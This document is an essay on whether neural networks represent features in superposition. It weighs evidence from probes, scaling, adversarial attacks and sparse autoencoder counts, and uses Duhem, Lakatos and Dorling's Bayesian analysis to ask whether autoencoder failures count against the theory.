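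In 2023, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and others looked for more specific evidence in Pythia models by training probes that could use only a few neurons to detect two-word phrases such as "social security". In early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, but a few of them together could identify the right phrase.

This would use neurons efficiently. If each phrase activates a different set of three neurons, ten neurons could represent 120 phrases. Many of the phrases would share one or two neurons, so their directions would overlap. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the overlaps would rarely cause errors.

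The experiment measured how well small groups of neurons detect particular phrases. It assumed that each phrase is a feature of the network and did not count the layer's features. It tested far fewer phrases than there are neurons, so the phrases' directions could in principle all be perpendicular. However, unrelated phrases activate the same neurons, which suggests that the total number of features is much larger. This makes the experiment better evidence for superposition than polysemantic neurons alone.

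The same researchers compared the statistics of the models' weights with those of toy models and inferred that the first quarter of the fully connected layers use much more superposition than the rest. Some broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. The amount of superposition may therefore vary a good deal within one model.

### Loss and the width of a model

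Shi and colleagues say superposition might also explain how models improve with size and why networks are vulnerable to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in their input.

A language model's loss, the error that training minimises, falls smoothly as the model gets wider. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if interference between features causes most of the error, doubling the width should halve it. Liu and others (2025) found this relation in a toy model with strong superposition. They also found that the loss of real language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to width.

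The shape of the curve doesn't establish superposition, because a network without superposition could produce the same curve. Suppose a layer of width m represents only the m most common features, each in its own dimension, and drops the others. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the total frequency of the dropped features is approximately proportional to 1/m. This explanation requires a particular distribution of frequencies, while interference can explain the curve under many distributions. That is some evidence for superposition, but not a direct observation of overlapping features.

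Liu and others therefore also measured overlaps in real models, treating each token as a feature. A language model's final weight matrix has one direction per token, so researchers can compare these directions without an autoencoder. The squared overlaps shrink with model width roughly as the theory predicts.

Treating tokens as the features avoids the problem of finding features, but it guarantees that there are more features than dimensions. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions must have overlapping token directions, however it was trained. The measurement shows how the model arranges its outputs, and it is an assumption that features inside the model, such as "this text is in French", are arranged the same way. Widening a model also changes more than its final matrix, so the loss may not fall because of reduced interference between tokens.

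### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Interference between features would explain how small changes to many features can add up to a large change in another. Suppose a thousand features each overlap by 0.02 with the feature an attacker wants to imitate. Changing each of them by 0.05 in the right direction raises the readout of the target feature by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as if it were fully present. If the features' directions were perpendicular to the target's, the same changes would have no effect on that readout.

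Stevinson and others (2026) tested this account in an image classifier and in small networks where they could control the amount of superposition. Attacks followed the pattern of interference, so the arrangement of the features predicted which changes an attack would make. In the control, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, and the attacks vanished.

The control makes this the strongest causal evidence so far. When the researchers changed the available space, the effect disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts. But they treated the classes as the features and chose the width of the layer themselves. The experiment shows what happens when a network has too little room for its classes, but not how many features an ordinary language model represents or whether interference causes most successful attacks on one.

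Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reasoned that if superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. In several kinds of image classifier, the effect depended on the task and the network's capacity. When the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, this training could increase the number of features while also making the network more robust. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell.

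The two results are compatible, because interference could help attackers even if a robust network has more features, provided the network arranges them so that their overlaps do less harm. The apparent conflict also depends on the feature count being accurate, and Bereska and colleagues counted features with a sparse autoencoder.

### Counting features with an autoencoder

The method of Bereska and colleagues adds up each latent's activation over many inputs and divides by the total for all latents. The resulting shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. The effective number of features, F, is the exponential of their entropy:

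F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 5 if five latents have equal shares, and close to 1 if one latent accounts for nearly all the activity. Dividing F by the number of neurons, N, gives a measure of superposition, ψ. A value above 1 supposedly means the network represents more features than it has neurons.

The coloured shapes from the discussion of canonical units show how this can go wrong. Suppose the nine combinations are equally common and the layer has six neurons. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape gives F = 6 and ψ = 1, which indicates no superposition. A dictionary with one latent for each combination gives F = 9 and ψ = 1.5. The activations are the same, but the usual sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. Likewise, twenty latents spaced evenly around a single circle in a plane would give ψ = 10.

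Bereska and colleagues write that if networks truly use superposition, autoencoders should recover the underlying features, which makes measurement possible. Using the resulting measure, ψ, as evidence for superposition would be circular, because the argument for trusting the latents assumes superposition. Even if networks do use superposition, it doesn't follow that autoencoders recover the features, and many experiments have cast doubt on whether they do.

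The measure has some independent support. In toy models with known features, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It can also indicate no superposition, as it did for compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, where ψ was at most 1. With suitable settings, the count stopped growing as the dictionary got larger, so dictionary size alone doesn't determine it. In Pythia-70M, ψ was highest in the early fully connected layers, where the 2023 study of neurons also inferred the most superposition from the weights. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is some evidence for the measure, although interpreting the results of either method relies on toy models.

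These checks make ψ more useful for comparing similar networks than for establishing an absolute count. An autoencoder that splits every feature in two would double F and could turn a true ψ of 0.8 into 1.6. This error might leave the ranking of layers unchanged, but it would wrongly suggest that features outnumber neurons.

### How much the hypothesis claims

Commenters disagreed about what this evidence shows under a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical methods of explaining neural networks. One criticised ARC's approach, and someone defending it replied that mechanistic interpretability had rarely beaten baselines on downstream tasks. The critic answered that this was the wrong standard for a young science, since Darwin's theory did not have to produce better crops to count as progress. The critic argued that the field should instead get credit for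 what it had learned about networks, including "strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition".

Another commenter disputed that example. They agreed there was strong evidence that a neuron does not do just one thing and that a model represents more "things" than it has dimensions, but argued that people would have predicted both without looking inside a model. In their view, the fact that transformers work at all rules out a limit of one thing per dimension. Toy models support a more specific theory, but the commenter saw no strong evidence for any very specific claim about larger models.

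A network can respond differently to far more things than it has dimensions without giving each one a direction. For example, ten dimensions that are each either on or off can distinguish 1,024 states. Superposition is the further claim that features have overlapping directions and that a decoder can read their strengths back. The success of transformers makes it nearly certain that networks distinguish more things than they have dimensions, but it provides much less support for this further claim.

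The first commenter largely agreed and separated four claims:

- Neurons respond to more than one feature.
- Features involve more than one neuron.
- Features are sparse.
- Features outnumber dimensions.

They thought that sparse features would lead to superposition in a well-trained network facing a complex problem, because not sharing the space would be inefficient. But they were far from certain that superposition exists in any truly basic description of a network's computation. The evidence they had in mind supported sparsity. Autoencoders produce more readable directions than principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

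Comparing sparse methods with principal component analysis can't show that features outnumber dimensions, because a sparse method can do better even when they don't. Suppose a network has exactly two features in two dimensions. The features are independent and sparse, have perpendicular directions, and vary by the same amount. The activations then vary equally in every direction in the plane, so principal component analysis can't identify the features' directions. A sparse method can, because each feature is usually absent.

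The other commenter also questioned the comparison, because a single latent explains only a tiny part of what a model does, while a principal component may explain much more. Readable latents therefore need not give a better overall account. With either method, written explanations can reproduce almost none of the model's performance. The first commenter accepted this but still found it surprising that enforcing sparsity helped so much, while allowing that this might reflect what people find interpretable more than it reflects the network. Random transformers are another reason for caution, since readable sparse latents can come from the tokens alone.

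By the end, the two sides disagreed more about how surprising the facts were than about the facts themselves. The general claim that models represent many more things than they have dimensions is well supported, but we can predict little from it about what an autoencoder should find. We can make useful predictions from the more specific claim that features are sparse and each has a single, recoverable direction, but that claim has much less independent support.

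### The missing count

The most direct evidence for superposition would be a layer in a trained language model with more recoverable features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues define a suitable measure, the packing degree, which is the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension. It depends on the kind of decoder, how often the features occur and how much error is acceptable. Measuring it requires a list of the network's features, which researchers usually don't have.

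A convincing test might use Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions. A researcher would need, say, 3,000 features that vary roughly independently and by equal amounts. The bound on linear readouts implies that any linear decoder would leave at least 696/3,000, or about 23%, of their total variance unexplained. If one nonlinear decoder explained nearly all of the variance on new text, the layer would hold more recoverable features than dimensions.

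Training 3,000 successful linear probes would not be enough to show superposition, because many labels can depend on a few features, as with the coloured shapes. The features should be properties that the model has to work out from context rather than tokens, since even an untrained model can represent more tokens than it has dimensions.

A full test would also need to show that the model uses these features. Shi and colleagues distinguish storing features from computing with them, and cite a result that a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them for certain families of tasks. So evidence that a layer holds many readable values doesn't show that the network can process all of them in that form.

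None of the experiments above provides such a count. Liu and others knew their features because they used tokens as the features, and Stevinson and others because they used classes. The work on neurons examined selected phrases, and Bereska and colleagues estimated a total from latents. Labelling thousands of independent properties by hand would be slow. The obvious alternative is to have a sparse autoencoder propose the list, but then the count would again depend on the recovery premise.

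## Whether blaming the tool rather than the theory is justified

Until someone counts the recoverable features in a trained layer, the argument about superposition will depend partly on how researchers interpret the failures of sparse autoencoders. As the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906, an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction takes further assumptions, for example about the instruments. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of the hypotheses or assumptions is false. The six premises are tested together in this way, so researchers can consistently keep superposition and give up the recovery premise, or do the opposite.

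### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice faced this choice with Newton's theory of gravity. By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's theory, gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet, and each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin searched near the position Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within one degree of it.

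The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was also shifting faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra motion from general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory.

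The two proposals were equally reasonable when Le Verrier made them, and only the searches distinguished them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for distinguishing such cases. He described science as a set of research programmes, each with a core theory and changeable auxiliary assumptions that protect it. A change to those assumptions is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them prove correct. It is degenerating if it only removes the conflict with the evidence.

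This rule is fairly permissive. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, notes that Lakatos himself conceded that people can defend any core theory "progressively" in this way. A good defence therefore also needs evidence that the blamed assumption is false.

### How far a failure should lower confidence

In *Bayesian personalism, the methodology of scientific research programmes, and Duhem's problem* (1979), Jon Dorling used probabilities to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions used to test it. His example was the moon, which was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this from Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in the calculation. The observations that had seemed to support Newton's theory now conflicted with it. Astronomers remained almost as confident in the theory and instead gave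 up the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter.

Dorling gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. He guessed that only 2% of the rival theories, weighted by plausibility, could explain the moon's motion without friction. With these figures, the failed prediction lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.897 and that of the assumption to 0.003, so the astronomers' reaction was reasonable.

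The same method works for sparse autoencoders, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose superposition has a probability of 0.9 and the five auxiliary assumptions together have 0.5, independently of it. If all six premises hold, the autoencoder fails on a task with probability 0.05. Otherwise, it fails with probability 0.8. The overall probability of failure is then

0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.4625.

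Of the 0.4625 total probability of failure, 0.3825 comes from cases where superposition is true, so the probability of superposition after a failure is 0.3825/0.4625, or 0.83. The probability of the auxiliary assumptions falls to 0.14. If the probability of superposition starts at 0.6 instead, it falls to 0.44, and that of the auxiliary assumptions falls to 0.30.

Repeating the experiment has a limited effect on these figures, because further failures make it more certain that at least one premise is false but don't show which. If the probabilities are the same for each failure, the probability of superposition never drops below 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, in the first case and 0.43 in the second. A long list of failed benchmarks therefore cannot settle whether the theory or the tool is at fault. The answer depends heavily on the starting probability of superposition, which has to come from evidence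 that does not involve autoencoders.

Whether to blame sparse autoencoders or superposition also depends on what results we would expect if superposition were false. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982), the starting probabilities matter less than how well rival theories explain the result. Suppose an astronomer had given the assumption about friction a probability of 0.9 and Newton's theory 0.6. The moon's motion would still have lowered the assumption to 0.07 and Newton's theory only to 0.56, because most rival theories could not explain that motion either.

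In the autoencoder example, the figure of 0.8 implies that the tool usually fails without superposition, even if the other five premises hold. That is doubtful, because an autoencoder can also recover sparse features whose directions are perpendicular. The last row of the table covers the case where the tool fails as rarely without superposition as with it.

| Superposition at the start | Chance of failure if only superposition is false | Superposition after a failure | Auxiliary assumptions after a failure |
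|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Under this last assumption, the autoencoder would succeed equally often with or without superposition, so neither its success nor its failure is evidence about whether superposition occurs.

Dorling adds that the choice between 0.6 and 0.9 depends partly on how much the theory includes. The general claim that networks represent more things than they have dimensions may warrant 0.9, but the more specific claim that features are sparse and each has a single recoverable direction warrants a lower figure. This version also includes the format premise, so evidence against that premise is evidence against the theory itself.

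### The argument for sparing superposition

Shi and colleagues make the fullest case for blaming the tool. They argue that the failures concern the sparse autoencoder or the way researchers evaluate it, whereas superposition concerns how the network assigns directions to its features. A sparse autoencoder estimates those directions from data, and its estimate can be wrong whatever the true directions are. In one of their examples, artificial data contain only two true features, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

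They also reviewed fifty open questions that Elhage et al. and Sharkey et al. had posed. Six now have negative answers, and all six are about dictionaries. One of them is whether the learned directions are the model's own. Whether superposition correctly describes trained models is still open.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also separate an estimator from its target, but they add the condition that the evidence must be able to single out one answer, or at least a group of equivalent answers. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two different dictionaries might explain a network's activations equally well, and only a further experiment could tell them apart. The problem would then be the evidence, and training a better autoencoder on the same activations would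 not fix it.

The argument of Shi and colleagues is sound, but it shows only that superposition could survive the failures. Whether it is reasonable to blame a particular premise depends on the answers to four questions:

- Is there evidence against the premise apart from the failure it is supposed to explain?
- Did the explanation predict anything new, and did the prediction hold when someone checked?
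- Do its supporters judge successes by the same standard as failures?
- Does it leave any stated result that would count against superposition?

The table gives a rough answer for each of the four premises that researchers most often blame.

| Premise blamed | Independent evidence | New predictions | Equal treatment | Result that would count against superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Strong | Held, but the gains were small | Often lacking | Possible once a network's features are known |
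| Format | Strong for a few features | Partly held | Often lacking | Only if "feature" has a fixed definition |
| Concept match | Weak | Mostly failed | Lacking | None |
| Selection | Strong | Held, but the gains varied | Mixed | None, since the blame passes to recovery |

### Blaming recovery

Artificial data provide evidence that sparse autoencoders recover features poorly, but those data may not resemble a real network. Networks trained on board games are a useful middle case because researchers know many of the relevant properties, such as which piece stands on which square. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a chess network in which linear probes scored 0.98 on these properties and the autoencoder's latents scored 0.48 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained information that the autoencoder captured poorly.

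A dictionary can also contain the right direction for a feature and still fail to detect it. In an artificial test, an autoencoder closely matched the directions of 22 known features, but for two of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17 features.

If poor recovery is to blame, better training should help, and it has. Fine-tuning on chat data narrowed the gap in the DeepMind study, and Matryoshka training reduced absorption. Another study used sentences in which GPT-2 small must predict who receives something. Autoencoders trained on such sentences came close to matching a dictionary that researchers built from the sentences' known attributes, while autoencoders trained on general text did worse on all three causal tests. But the researchers tuned the specialised autoencoders more thoroughly, which may account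 for some of the difference.

So the recovery explanation is more like the Neptune hypothesis than the Vulcan one. Neptune was massive enough to explain most of the error in Uranus's predicted path, but improvements in recovery have so far explained only part of the autoencoders' underperformance, and they have rarely produced a clear win over a dense probe.

Work that treats autoencoders' successes and failures equally is harder to find. If autoencoders are too unreliable for their failures to be evidence against superposition, then their successes aren't evidence for it either. Shi and colleagues describe two relevant studies. In a forecasting network, widening the autoencoder's dictionary changed performance by only 0.2% on average, and the author concluded that the network did not need superposition. In networks trained on single-cell data, almost all the latents were absent from the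 main directions of a standard matrix decomposition, and the author took this as evidence for superposition. Both conclusions assume that the dictionary shows how the network represents its features, so anyone who blames weak performance on the autoencoder's failure to recover those features should reject both.

Readable latents should be treated with the same caution, because random directions can also seem readable. In an older study of the language model BERT, annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most activated a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

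An independently justified list of a trained network's features could eventually let researchers rule out poor recovery as the explanation. If a dictionary recovered those features and still performed poorly on tasks that depend on them, recovery would not be the cause. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so people can keep blaming recovery indefinitely.

### Blaming the format

The experiments on weekdays and character counts are good evidence that some features are not single directions, and this evidence does not depend on sparse autoencoders' poor benchmark results. But researchers have found few such cases, and none concerns a label such as harmful intent.

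If part of an activation does not fit a sparse dictionary, some error should remain however large the dictionary gets. Shi and colleagues report a formula that one study fitted to autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the site of many of the probing experiments. With n latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That fits the prediction, but the limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured, and it could have other causes. A study of vision models tested the format more directly by comparing ordinary dictionaries with ones made of small blocks of directions. The blocks gave a shorter description of the activations, which supports the explanation, though a shorter description doesn't necessarily produce a better classifier.

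Judging the successes of sparse autoencoders by the same standard as their failures would weaken some of the evidence for superposition. If a latent fails as a probe because it covers only a short stretch of a curve, it is not a feature, and it should not be counted as one to show that features outnumber dimensions.

Blaming the tool could also protect superposition from every result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as a field that produces falsifiable explanations. They don't assume that features take a particular form, and they point out that sparse autoencoders do. Leaving the form open is reasonable for a whole field, but it would make superposition very hard to refute, because any feature that didn't fit the theory might have some other form. Defenders of superposition would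 need to say before a test which features they expect to be single directions.

### Blaming the labels

There is little independent evidence that the models lacked the concepts in the failed tasks. The claim that they did is based mostly on the failures themselves and on the reasonable idea that a language model does not need some human categories.

If a mismatch between labels and features explained the weak results, an autoencoder should do about as well as a dense probe when a label matches something the network represents. In the first-letter experiments, the probe's direction affected Gemma's answers, yet the latents still did worse than the probes. They also did worse in *SynthSAEBench*, where the labels are the features themselves, and on the chess properties. The mismatch therefore can't be the main explanation, though it may add to the losses on vaguer tasks. Measuring how much it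 adds would require comparing the gap on labels that pass an independent test with the gap on labels that don't.

This explanation also weakens the usual evidence for autoencoders. Researchers often treat a latent as a success because people can describe what it responds to. But if probes fail because the model's concepts differ from human ones, a neat human description is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's concepts.

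Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. Blaming the labels for most of the failures would cast doubt on this conjecture. Superposition could still be true, but there would be much less reason to build dictionaries for people to read.

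This explanation lets anyone declare a label unsuitable after the experiment, so no result on a task could count against superposition. Of the four explanations, it is the most like proposing the planet Vulcan. A researcher could make it testable by checking the label before the experiment, for example by changing the activation along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model behaves as the label implies.

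### Blaming the choice of latents

In AxBench, using labelled examples to choose better latents from the same dictionary closed most of the gap in concept detection, which is unusually clear evidence that selection was at fault there. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen did improve steering by selecting latents by human tags, though prompting still steered better.

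If selection is to blame, better information about latents should lead to better choices. Shi and colleagues report a small test of this from Anthropic, using the latents of transcoders, a related tool that imitates a layer's computation. Given three to five similar latents, a language model had to pick the one that would steer a prompt. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent, 0.381 when it also saw the latents' connections to later parts of the network, and 0.355 with further information. The prediction held, but choosing well remained difficult, and the test covered only ten groups of latents.

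The standard of evidence for successes varies. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a very large search, so some good results probably arose by chance. They compared the selected latents with randomly picked ones, which is a useful control. A stricter control would run the same search over a dictionary of random directions, since Korznikov and colleagues found that such dictionaries retain much of the benefit in probing.

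Researchers can rule out poor latent selection as the explanation by showing that no latent in the dictionary works, alone or in combination. The blame would then fall on the autoencoder's recovery of features rather than on superposition. DeepMind's experiment with reconstructed activations had already ruled out selection for harmful intent, since it did not depend on choosing latents.

### Whether superposition has lost its content

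A critic could object that whenever one explanation for the weak results fails, another is available, and none of them counts against the theory. Researchers built sparse autoencoders because of superposition and at first treated readable latents as evidence for it. If the later failures don't count as evidence against it, superposition seems to be compatible with any result on any task, and a theory that rules nothing out has no content.

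A defender of superposition would naturally reply that the hypothesis never predicted that autoencoders would be useful. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that it was true "in certain toy models", and they listed as an open question whether a statistical test could detect superposition. *Case Study*, an undated assessment of superposition against criteria from several sciences, lists three predictions that the hypothesis does make: that feature directions become nearly perpendicular when features outnumber dimensions, that interference depends on how often features occur together, and that networks move from dedicated neurons to shared ones as the number of features grows. It finds good support for all three in toy models, but for real models it calls superposition "a validated theory looking for a confirmed instance".

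This reply is right about the hypothesis but not about the research programme around it. Many researchers expected a dictionary of features to help with monitoring and control, and their programme needed all six premises. Many of the programme's predictions about tasks failed. In Lakatos's terms, the core theory has survived, but much of the protective belt of assumptions that gave it practical consequences has not. Anyone who makes this reply must also give up the early successes as evidence. *Case Study* criticises papers on autoencoders for sometimes treating superposition in real models as established, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* also stresses that it is still a hypothesis.

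The theory could regain some content through other predictions. After their experiments, Bereska and colleagues replaced the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition with one that its effect depends on the task and the network's capacity. By Lakatos's rule, this change will be progressive if someone can use the new prediction to predict the outcome for a new network before training it. So far it mainly describes results the researchers already had.

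Elhage and colleagues made the bolder prediction that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, should contain less superposition. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. But if only active neurons use compute, a network could give every feature its own neuron without using more compute. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

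### Observations that would count against superposition

A layer with no more recoverable features than dimensions would be the clearest evidence against superposition, but it is much harder to establish than the opposite. One decoder that reads more features than the layer has dimensions is enough to support superposition, but refuting it, as Shi and colleagues point out, requires showing that no permitted decoder could do so. A failed autoencoder does not show this. The result would also apply only to the features on the researchers' list, and someone could always object that the list was incomplete.

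Researchers can rule out every decoder by finding inputs that differ in a feature but produce the same activation. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1. On a third of those inputs, the activation is the same as on an equally large set of inputs without the feature. No decoder can tell the two sets apart, so the best output for both is 0.5, which leaves at least about 17% of the feature's variance unexplained. If the permitted error is 10%, the feature isn't recoverable. Enough cases like this would put an upper limit on the count. Activations are rarely identical in practice, so researchers would first have to decide how small a difference the network can use.

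Researchers would also refute superposition in a particular layer if they could rotate its perpendicular axes so that each stood for one feature, and these features explained everything that later layers do with the activation. Polysemantic neurons would not count against this finding. Shi and colleagues note that they arise even in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how often this happens in trained models.

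If features share directions because a model has too few dimensions, the same features should overlap less in a wider version of that model. Overlap that stayed constant as the width grew would be evidence against this explanation, but not against superposition as a description of the geometry. Correlated features complicate this test because networks can benefit from letting them overlap, as Prieto and colleagues found.

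Finally, if features interfere, a model should confuse two active features more often when their directions overlap more. *Case Study* notes that nobody has systematically measured how steering one feature in a real model affects the others as the steering gets stronger. If the expected confusions did not appear, that would count against the claim that features interfere. But *Case Study* suggests that later layers might correct the interference, which would also explain a negative result. Researchers would therefore need to measure that correction separately, or state beforehand how much of it they will assume.
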